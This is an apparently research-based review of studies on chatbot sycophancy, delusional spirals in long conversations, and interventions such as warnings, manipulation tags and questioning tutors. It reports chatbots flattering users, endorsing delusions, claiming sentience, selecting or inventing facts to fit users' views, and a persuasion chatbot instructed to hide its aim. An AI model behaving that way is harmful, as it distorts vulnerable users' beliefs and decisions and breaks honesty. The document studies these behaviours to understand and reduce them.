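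The extra reliability made less difference to the people in the study than one might expect. They changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no reliable difference between versions. They lost confidence in 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% with the ordinary one, though this result became uncertain after correction for multiple tests. In a second experiment, 198 people each used one of the versions to improve two emails. Those using the objective version added more words than those using the mildly sycophantic one, but their emails were no better. The emails were simple, such as a complaint about the wrong headphones, so there may have been little to criticise.

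The objective version had instructions to be respectful but none to be warm, so people may have rated it low because of its tone rather than its honesty. To find out, researchers would need to compare two versions that raise the same objections in different tones. One could tell the user with the dull tasks, "You have no evidence that your manager wants you to leave." The other could say, "That sounds miserable, and I can see why you're worried. Did anything else change when the dull tasks started?"

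## Long conversations in ordinary use

Most of the experiments on agreement lasted only a few minutes. In ordinary use, someone can return to the same subject for weeks, starting each conversation from the conclusion of the last. An influence too small to matter in one conversation might add up over many. Researchers can't ethically try to talk people into delusions over several months, so the evidence comes mainly from records of real conversations and from simulations.

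### How an idea can grow

Imagine a user who mentions that they slept better on two nights when the wifi was off. If the assistant makes the idea slightly larger each time it restates it, the conversation could develop like this:

| Round | The user's idea | What the assistant's restatement adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They slept better on two nights without wifi | A general rule: wifi harms their sleep |
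| 2 | Wifi harms their sleep | A cause: their body is unusually sensitive to wireless signals |
| 3 | They are unusually sensitive to wireless signals | A larger meaning: they have found a cause of insomnia that doctors missed |

In each round the user adopts the larger version of the claim, and the next round starts from there. By the third round the conversation is about a medical discovery, but the evidence is still two nights' sleep. The user may have slept better because they had nothing to watch and went to bed early.

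Each addition to an account can look reasonable beside the one before it. But if each of five additions has an 80% chance of being true, given that everything before it is true, the whole account has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of being true. A user who checks only the latest addition will be much more confident in the account than that.

The loop stops if the user rejects something the assistant added or tests it, for example by leaving the wifi on for a week and still going to bed early. But people tend to accept the assistant's restatements.

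### Chat logs from 19 people

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Many of the participants came from a support group, some had appeared in news stories, and one died by suicide. About half the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient.

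The researchers read samples of the logs and listed 28 behaviours to look for. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read every message along with the three before it and scored how well each behaviour matched. To check the model, three people judged each of 560 messages. The model agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.57. A similar measure of agreement among the people was 0.61.

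Those averages hide large differences between behaviours:

| Behaviour | Share of messages the model marked | Marked messages in the check that most human judges confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas great significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
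| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The shares are averages across the 19 people, so the heaviest users don't dominate them. The figure for praise seems reliable. The figure for restatement could be far too high. If human judges would confirm only a third of all the marked messages, the true share would be about 12%. But nine messages are too few to make that correction confidently, and Moore and colleagues suspect that the model may recognise restatements better than people do.

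The paper also gives two totals for the share of chatbot messages that show sycophancy, more than 80% in the introduction and more than 70% in a figure caption. The detailed table has no total, and its 65% for praise alone is consistent with either. The text also calls restatement the most common form of sycophancy, although praise is well ahead in the table.

Moore and colleagues counted every restatement as sycophancy, even when it was accurate. The career chatbot restated or interpreted people's words far more often than the chatbots they studied, so the 36.3% figure is not evidence that those chatbots restated unusually often or that restating caused the harm.

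While reading the logs, the team noticed a pattern closer to the loop, in which the chatbot would often rephrase what a user had said, extend it, and then tell them that they were unique or that the idea had grand implications. In one case, a user recalled discussing whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, and the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". The researchers did not count how often this happened, and the 36.3% figure doesn't measure it because their definition of restatement excluded replies that added much new content.

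Researchers can't tell from these logs what causes a delusion. The study included only people who reported harm and left out logs with no sign of delusional thinking. It had no comparison group of people who had talked to a chatbot as much without harm. Two people supplied 48% of the messages, and of the messages whose model could be identified, 81% involved the older GPT-4o. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people about similar experiences, but the two studies share many participants, so the interviews add little independent evidence.

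After a message in which the chatbot presented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer than after other messages at the same relative point. Such claims may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to prompt the chatbot to make them.

### Does the chatbot influence the user?

Perhaps these people would have developed the same beliefs anyway and merely discussed them with a chatbot. People have also had delusions about radio and television, and those technologies did not necessarily cause them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility using the same 19 people's logs.

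Researchers built a statistical model that uses the earlier messages in a conversation to predict whether a message will endorse a delusion. In the model, each message's influence fades as the conversation continues. The model fitted the logs clearly better when it included chatbots' influence on users than when it included only users' influence on chatbots and each side's influence on itself.

Mehta and colleagues estimated four kinds of influence. The last column below converts their average effects into a more familiar form, using a message that would otherwise have a 10% chance of endorsing a delusion:

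| Influence | Messages until half of it has faded | A 10% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 | 25% |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 | 14% |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | 14% |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | 12% |

The user's influence on the chatbot is by far the strongest at first, but it fades so quickly that its average effect is the smallest. A user's delusional message tends to bring agreement in the next reply. After that, the chatbot's own earlier messages do the most to sustain the idea. This makes sense because a language model normally receives the conversation so far as part of its input. Once it has written that the user is sensitive to wireless signals, that sentence can shape everything it writes next.

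The evidence still shows only which messages came first. If a conversation turned to a user's theory of physics for an hour, both sides would endorse the theory throughout, and each message could appear to have caused the next. The labels may add to the problem, because the model that labelled each message was also given the three before it, and one delusional message might have made it more likely to label the next as delusional. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats the labels as free of error and can't prove causation.

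### A logical user and a flattering chatbot

The people in these logs may have been vulnerable before they ever opened a chatbot. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether the loop could also mislead someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence they receive. They simulated a user trying to work out whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are, but the user starts at 50%. Each conversation has 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

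1. The user voices an opinion. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever supports the opinion the user has just voiced, or makes one up.
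4. The user updates their belief with Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot picked at random.

Each fact multiplies or divides the user's odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. To become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, the user must receive 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones. Fewer than 1% of users become that sure with an impartial chatbot, compared with half of users when the chatbot is always sycophantic and free to invent facts. The user's first opinion is equally likely to go either way, and the sycophantic chatbot then supplies evidence for it. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, and the risk was higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic.

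Banning invented facts reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot will report a misleading fact unless both of its facts happen to be accurate:

chance of a misleading fact = 1 − 0.6² = 64%

If the user says vaccines are safe, the chatbot will report a misleading fact only when it has nothing else:

chance of a misleading fact = 0.4² = 16%

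A user at 50% voices each opinion half the time, so the average is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot, and the chatbot favours neither answer at the start. But once the user is more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous, the next fact is more likely to be misleading than accurate. Three misleading facts in a row at the beginning are enough to push the user past that point. From there the belief tends to strengthen itself, even though every fact the chatbot reports is true.

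Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was during the conversation. These users were much less likely to become certain of the false belief, but at some levels of sycophancy the risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot. The chatbot that reported only true facts misled them more often than the one that invented facts, probably because its bias was harder to detect.

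But the remaining risk for informed users is small. If a user starts at 50% and accurately understands how the chatbot might behave, probability theory limits their chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer to about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. The large effects come from users who wrongly assume that the chatbot chooses its facts at random, the same mistake as in Batista and Griffiths' number example.

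The simulation also leaves out most of what usually corrects people. Its user has no doctor, no friends and no prior knowledge of vaccines, and never asks for the other side of the argument. On the other hand, few real people weigh evidence as carefully as the simulated user does. The result shows that the loop can work even when the user makes no errors in arithmetic, but not how often it does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's much shorter conversations, an ordinary chatbot instead made real people's choices more moderate.

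### Hallucinating with an AI

When a chatbot states something false, people often say it has hallucinated. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) argues that people can also hallucinate with an AI. The paper, published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026, starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can be spread across a person and the things they think with. On this theory, if someone relies on a notebook to remember appointments, a wrong date in the notebook becomes a mistake in their memory.

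An AI can introduce errors in the same way, but unlike a notebook, it can also develop a false belief that the user brought to the conversation. In the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*, Osler says that an AI often treats the user's interpretation of reality as the basis for the conversation. The user then gets agreement from something that seems technically authoritative and feels like a companion.

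The chat logs fit part of this account. Chatbots responded strongly to users' delusional messages and often extended users' ideas. But starting from someone's interpretation doesn't have to strengthen it. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI also started from the person's own account but then argued against it, and belief in the conspiracy fell. Mehta and colleagues' estimates also suggest that after a few messages the conversation may depend as much on what the chatbot has said as on what the user brought.

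It is harder to test whether the delusion is distributed, meaning that the user and the chatbot sustain it together, because simple persuasion could produce the same chat logs. Researchers could follow people after they stop using the chatbot. A belief that the two sustained together should weaken once the user is alone, whereas one that the user had fully adopted might last. But the results would be difficult to interpret, because the effects of ordinary persuasion also fade. Osler's argument also draws on cases in which AI had affirmed and built on false beliefs. These cases can show that this happens, but not how often.

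### How often conversations go wrong

For an estimate of frequency, researchers need conversations that they haven't selected for harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, Claude models did the reading and rated each relevant conversation for three risks:

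- **Distorted beliefs:** the assistant confirms a false or unfounded idea, such as a plot against the user.
- **Distorted value judgements:** the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, for example whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Distorted actions:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending messages to a partner exactly as the assistant wrote them.

The ratings mostly concern what a conversation could lead to, because the transcripts seldom show what people went on to believe or do. The rates depend heavily on what the study counted and on which conversations:

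| What the study counted | Conversations included | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | All | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | All | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that the user had taken a distorted action | All | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
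| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Software development | Under 1% |

The 8% is much higher than the 0.076% partly because it includes moderate risks, such as regularly asking the assistant what to do, and covers a topic where people are especially likely to ask for personal judgements. The user with the dull tasks is closer to this group than to the people asking for help with software, which accounted for about 40% of conversations.

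None of these figures is a share of users. If severe risks of distorted beliefs were spread evenly at random across conversations, about 75% of people who had five conversations a day with Claude, or 1,825 a year, would encounter at least one in a year. If the risks were concentrated among a few people, those people might encounter them every day and most users never would. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they can't tell which case is closer to the truth or follow a belief that grows over several weeks.

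The rates could be too low, because a user who quietly adopts a false belief leaves no sign of it in the transcript. They could also be too high, because even a very accurate classifier can produce many false alarms when it looks for something rare. If it wrongly flagged an adopted false belief in one of every 2,000 harmless conversations, it would flag about 750 of the 1.5 million, roughly as many as the study found in total. In the researchers' checks, the model's severity ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale that isn't precise enough to rule out this many false alarms.

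The study contains some evidence of the loop. In conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, the assistant usually validated what the user thought and seldom invented information. Users typically asked for confirmation and built on it, and in most groups of similar conversations the distortion grew as the exchange continued. Conversations in which users handed value judgements or decisions to the assistant were more often stable, with users returning for the same kind of answer. These patterns come from AI-written summaries of groups of conversations, and Sharma and colleagues found that the summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts.

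Users seemed to like many of the risky conversations. The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when people had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, but this is to be expected because the study recognised many of these cases by the users' expressions of regret.

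The share of rated conversations with these risks rose over the year. Newer models may have contributed, but people may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The data can't separate these explanations. People who rate conversations are also not typical of all users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less agreeable reply to the same message.

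### Long conversations that help

None of these studies counted conversations that had made people's beliefs more accurate. Anthropic describes most of the 1.5 million conversations as helpful and productive, and the vast majority showed no meaningful sign of the three risks. But a conversation can be helpful and harmless without clarifying someone's thinking, as when a person asks for a soup recipe and gets one.

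Some evidence suggests that longer use can help people in other ways. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a therapy chatbot for adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Chatbot users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. But the trial measured symptoms, and people can feel better without understanding a problem more accurately.

The same loop could also improve a belief over time. If the assistant had restated the user's first message as "you slept better on two nights" and suggested turning the wifi off on random nights for a month, with the same bedtime throughout, the next conversation could have started from better evidence. Many people may already use assistants this way. They would have no reason to join a support group or send their chat logs to a study of harm, and Sharma and colleagues would have rated their conversations only as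 free of risk.

Researchers could choose long conversations at random and ask the users what they believed and why, both at the beginning and several weeks later. They could then check the claims that have a factual answer. This would show how often long conversations make beliefs more accurate and how often they distort them, which researchers can't learn from the chat logs or the Claude study.

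## Instructions, warnings and interfaces that alter the effects

A change that helps people resist being misled by an assistant may also make them less open to its help. Ideally, it would weaken the effect of bad arguments more than that of good ones. Researchers have tried changing what people know before they start, what they see on screen and how the assistant replies, but few studies measured both how much less people were misled and how much less they were helped.

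### Warnings before the conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants saw a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The control groups saw no warning. All participants then discussed politics with a model instructed to change their minds. They discussed housing with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 topics with Grok 4.5 in the second.

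Across the two experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The reduction was small in absolute terms, about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would argue made no detectable difference beyond the general warning.

The 48% figure could understate how much the warning protected people. The model almost always argued against a person's starting position, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle even without persuasion. Some of the measured change may therefore have been drift, which a warning can't prevent, so the warning may have removed more than half of the actual persuasion.

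In Britain, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 people talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, with instructions to persuade people with facts and to hide that it was doing so. It behaved identically for everyone, but people saw different information about it:

| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
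|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group knew, including the people who saw no label. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. This experiment gives little reason to expect that requirement to reduce persuasion.

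People who saw the instructions reported arguing back more, which fits Tomaino's finding that people are harder to persuade when they argue. But the researchers asked about arguing back only after people had rated the policy, so they can't show that it caused the smaller shift.

Two earlier warnings, one that an AI would try to talk people out of a conspiracy theory and one that a writing assistant was biased, seemed to have no effect. The first result conflicts with the newer ones less than it appears to. Halving the usual effect would have made the fall in belief about 5.5 points smaller, which is within the range that Costello and colleagues reported for their warning. The writing assistant may be different because it's easier to argue with a chatbot's case for a policy than with half a sentence that appears while you are typing.

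None of these studies tested whether a warning also reduces accurate learning. Suppose a sound argument would move someone 12 points towards the truth, and a misleading one would move them 12 points away from it. A warning that halves both effects prevents six points of error but also six points of learning. With a better warning, the sound argument might still move them 11 points, and the misleading one only three. Both warnings would appear successful in an experiment where the chatbot only misleads people.

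Orchinik and Rand found no reliable fall in people's general trust in AI, so the warning doesn't seem to have made people dismiss AI altogether. But someone can trust AI as much as before and still ignore a true claim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot made the same kind of case for the policy to every group, and the people who saw its instructions presumably discounted some true claims along with the doubtful ones.

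### Training people to use AI as a thought partner

A company might instead teach its staff a better way of working with an assistant. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tried this with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and everyone in the study used its assistant, Copilot.

Half the employees learned to treat the AI as a "thought partner" that needs background and feedback, and practised improving its work over several messages. The others learned about Copilot's features and basic prompting. Everyone then wrote a response to three concerns about the company's use of AI: privacy, job losses and energy use.

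The training made no reliable difference on the measure the researchers had planned to use. The documents averaged 18.1 out of 20 in the thought-partner group and 17.3 in the other (p = 0.22). Another language model marked the documents and gave 68% of them full marks, which left little room for one group to do better. Human markers gave an average of 11.8 on a sample from the same task.

Of the documents submitted, 77% in the thought-partner group received full marks, compared with 62% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. However, the researchers chose this comparison after seeing how many scores were at the maximum, and it leaves out everyone who submitted nothing, which was 55% of the thought-partner group and 37% of the other. The thought-partner group has no advantage when all 194 people assigned to each group are counted, since 67 of them (35%) produced a document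 with full marks, compared with 76 (39%) in the other group.

Another problem is that the thought-partner group worked in the afternoon and the other group in the morning. The afternoon group had also just finished a difficult exercise, in which pairs had to discuss a plan by video and have Copilot draft it from the transcript. In that exercise, 27% of the pairs produced nothing, and the plans averaged 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for pairs who worked however they liked. After the thought-partner training, the group became more enthusiastic about experimenting with AI, but Farach and colleagues think the group was probably just recovering from the exercise.

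The experiment was too flawed to show whether thought-partner training works. It also measured the quality of documents written with AI, not whether anyone understood the issues better.

### Questions in place of explanations

An assistant that has spotted a mistake can explain it or ask a question that leads the user to it. In an early test, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some received no feedback, some an AI's explanation, and some the relevant information as a question.

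Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design advice, reproduces one of the statements. The statement is that governments can't bring about equality of opportunity, and the only evidence given is that Britain repealed an equality bill from 2010. The AI asked whether the failure of one bill means that every other government action must fail too.

MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that people who received questions from an AI were better at recognising flawed statements than people who received explanations or no feedback. They were also keener to check other sources. But the AI in this study was always correct, and its question about the bill almost gives the answer away. A leading question from an assistant that is wrong might be just as effective at leading people into a mistake.

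In a newer study, *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 factual claims, with the option of getting advice in one of eight styles. Advice phrased as questions produced no reliable improvement in accuracy, and people took 18 seconds longer over each claim than they did with a plain statement of the evidence. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points. Confidence rose with every style, including those that didn't improve accuracy.

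The questions in the two studies required different amounts of prior knowledge. One claim in Sabouri's study was that Phil Knight founded the sportswear company ASICS, and the advice asked how Nike and ASICS were connected. Someone who doesn't know that Knight co-founded Nike would struggle to answer that. The question about the equality bill already contained everything people needed to answer it. The comparison between styles is also rough, because the researchers wrote the advice by hand and used each style for only five claims.

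Questions can work better when people have time to answer and the assistant responds. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 adults to turn descriptions of fences into equations. In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides *x* and *y*, and a 10-foot gate needs no fencing. The correct equation is:

2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500

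Many people might forget the gate and write 2*x* + 2*y* = 500. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of feedback. One group saw the correct equation, a second saw a standard explanation of it, a third saw that explanation plus an AI's explanation of their own mistake, and a fourth talked to an AI tutor that asked questions until they could correct their mistake. Such a tutor might ask how much of the side with the gate needs fencing.

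People corrected 64% of their errors while talking to the tutor. On later questions like those they had practised, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read explanations. The researchers had predicted no such benefit. Explaining people's own mistakes to them worked no better than the standard explanation, and neither was reliably better than just showing the correct equation. But the tutor's sessions took nearly twice as long, so some of the gain might have come from the extra time. A fair test would give the other groups more problems to solve in that time.

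This tutor also had the correct equation to guide people towards, and the hint mode that Eleftheriou and colleagues tested on the coin puzzle had the correct answer. An assistant has no such answer when someone asks about their own life.

### Questions about a personal decision

Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023), in *Thinking Assistants*, came closer to the job complaint. They asked 80 people whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years. People were in one of four groups:

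- writing their thoughts in a text box
- talking to a chatbot that only asked questions
- talking to a chatbot that gave advice
- talking to a chatbot that combined advice with questions.

Two people who didn't know which group each text came from counted the reasons and strategies in it. The group whose chatbot combined questions and advice produced significantly more of them than any of the other three groups. People whose chatbot only asked questions sometimes found the questions hard to answer or felt that they led nowhere. Of the 20 people who received only advice, eight complained about long messages full of information.

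The comparison with the text box is useful but not quite fair, because people with a chatbot had to exchange at least ten messages, while people with the text box could stop after 30 words and five minutes. The chatbot's advice may also have given people strategies to repeat. People in all four groups gave similar ratings of how deeply they had thought and how many new insights they'd had. A longer list of reasons doesn't necessarily include the one that matters.

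Questions can change people's opinions too, so limiting an assistant to questions doesn't ensure that it leaves their views unchanged. In experiments reported in *Beyond argumentation*, an AI asked people to give arguments for their own position on gun regulation. Those with extreme positions became more moderate than those who wrote about the issue on their own. This is surprising because people who listed their reasons in the 2013 policy experiments did not become more moderate. The AI's responses may account for the difference.

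*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) warns that people who reflect only when a tool prompts them may never develop the habit themselves. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) offers slight evidence against this. It studied a tool that asked actors questions about their characters instead of writing for them. After losing access to the tool, the actors rated how often they recalled its questions or came up with similar ones at 4.87 out of seven. That is only a little above the midpoint, and the rating is self-reported.

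### Marking manipulation as it happens

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that can point to the sentence that is persuading the user, which a warning before the conversation can't do. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

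About half of these people saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. Small tags then marked the replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. People could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic and its possible aim. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. Their confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups.

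The 78% doesn't show that tags work better than a warning. DISARM also included a warning, and its chatbot's manipulation was probably easier to resent than a political argument. Some people may also have given a lower rating because they had just learned that the chatbot was trying to raise it. Measuring what the tags add would require a group that saw only the warning.

Smith and colleagues also sorted the 1,927 messages that people with DISARM sent. In about 40% of them, people carried on with the conversation without resisting. The more of these messages someone sent, the further their beliefs tended to move towards the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28). People who disputed its arguments or expressed doubt tended to move less. Accusing the chatbot of manipulation was not clearly linked to the direction of the change.

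A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the differences between people, and the causation may run the other way, since someone who already finds the advice convincing has little reason to object to it. The finding therefore doesn't show that users can protect themselves just by objecting more often.

A more basic limitation is that DISARM relied on the chatbot writing down its planned tactic before each reply, and companies don't normally give users such a plan. When the researchers had a language model look for tactics using only the text, its labels hardly agreed with people's, and the people agreed only moderately with one another. Detecting an innocent restatement that adds an unsupported cause could be harder still, because the assistant has no plan to manipulate.

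### What developers want their assistants to do

Developers can also try to change the assistant's behaviour directly. Anthropic has a document, which it calls a constitution, describing how it wants its Claude models to act. The January 2026 version says that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their reliance on it. Claude should also offer balanced perspectives where relevant and respect people's right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. Anthropic treats any influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

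OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its 2025 versions say that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that the assistant should be a sounding board rather than a source of praise. They also say it should not steer users towards an agenda of its own.

These statements describe what the companies intend, and models don't always behave that way. In the tests by Vennemeyer and colleagues, both companies' models often praised people's moral reasoning excessively. Developers also can't assume that a model will follow a sensible instruction. The career chatbot was instructed to challenge people but hardly ever did, whereas instructing an AI to use only accurate arguments greatly weakened its case for conspiracy theories.

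Both companies and Google also offer study modes. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes ChatGPT's Study Mode as taking learners through a problem with questions and hints instead of showing them the full answer. Google's Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and uses short prompts to check understanding. *TeachLM* (2025) reports that in informal tests, these two modes and Anthropic's Learning Mode often gave away answers, overlooked what the student was working on and used multiple-choice questions more than open ones. The companies have since replaced the underlying models.

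Trials of similar tutors have produced modest results. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in which Khanmigo, a tutor made by the education charity Khan Academy, raised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. In the high school experiment by Bastani and others, unrestricted help from GPT-4 lowered students' later scores. A version that gave hints avoided this fall, but students who used it learned no more than those who used a textbook and notes.

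A tutor can only help students who use it. In the Khanmigo trial, students turned to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Asher's fence tutor began a conversation after every answer, so nobody had to ask for help. A study mode that people must switch on is also likely to be underused, especially by those who don't realise they have misunderstood something.

### A reply to the job complaint

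None of these tools was designed for the user who wrote, "My manager keeps giving me the dull tasks, and I'm thinking of quitting." But an assistant could use some of the same ideas in its reply:

> It sounds as though you've been getting a lot of dull work and are thinking about leaving, but haven't decided. What would you change about that summary? Your manager may not value your work, but that's my guess and you haven't said it. Or somebody may be away and you're covering their routine jobs. When did the dull tasks start, and are your colleagues getting them too?

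The reply keeps the user's uncertainty about leaving, and it asks what they would change instead of whether the summary is right. It ends with questions that the user can answer or look into, and it doesn't ask for a decision. The evidence for these features varies:

| Feature | Closest evidence | Tested in conversations like this one? |
|---|---|---|
| Tentative restatement | Studies of how models change people's texts | No |
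| Marking what the assistant has added | DISARM's tags, which marked deliberate manipulation | No |
| Asking what to correct | Studies showing that people tend to accept restatements | No |
| A rival reading | Sabouri and colleagues' advice offering other interpretations, which brought no reliable gain in accuracy | No, only with factual claims |
| Questions combined with information | Park and colleagues' chatbot, which drew out more reasons | Partly, but without checking whether the reasons were good |

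People in Sabouri's study also disliked advice that offered other interpretations, and some said it made them more confused. One such interpretation was that the baseball player Ty Cobb might have been born in the country of Georgia. A colleague's absence is more plausible, and the user can easily check it, but a reply that lists six possible explanations could be just as annoying.

Even this careful reply frames the problem, because both of its readings are about why the manager hands out the dull tasks. If the user is just tired of the job and would want to leave no matter who assigned the work, neither reading helps. The question about the summary is then their best chance to say so.
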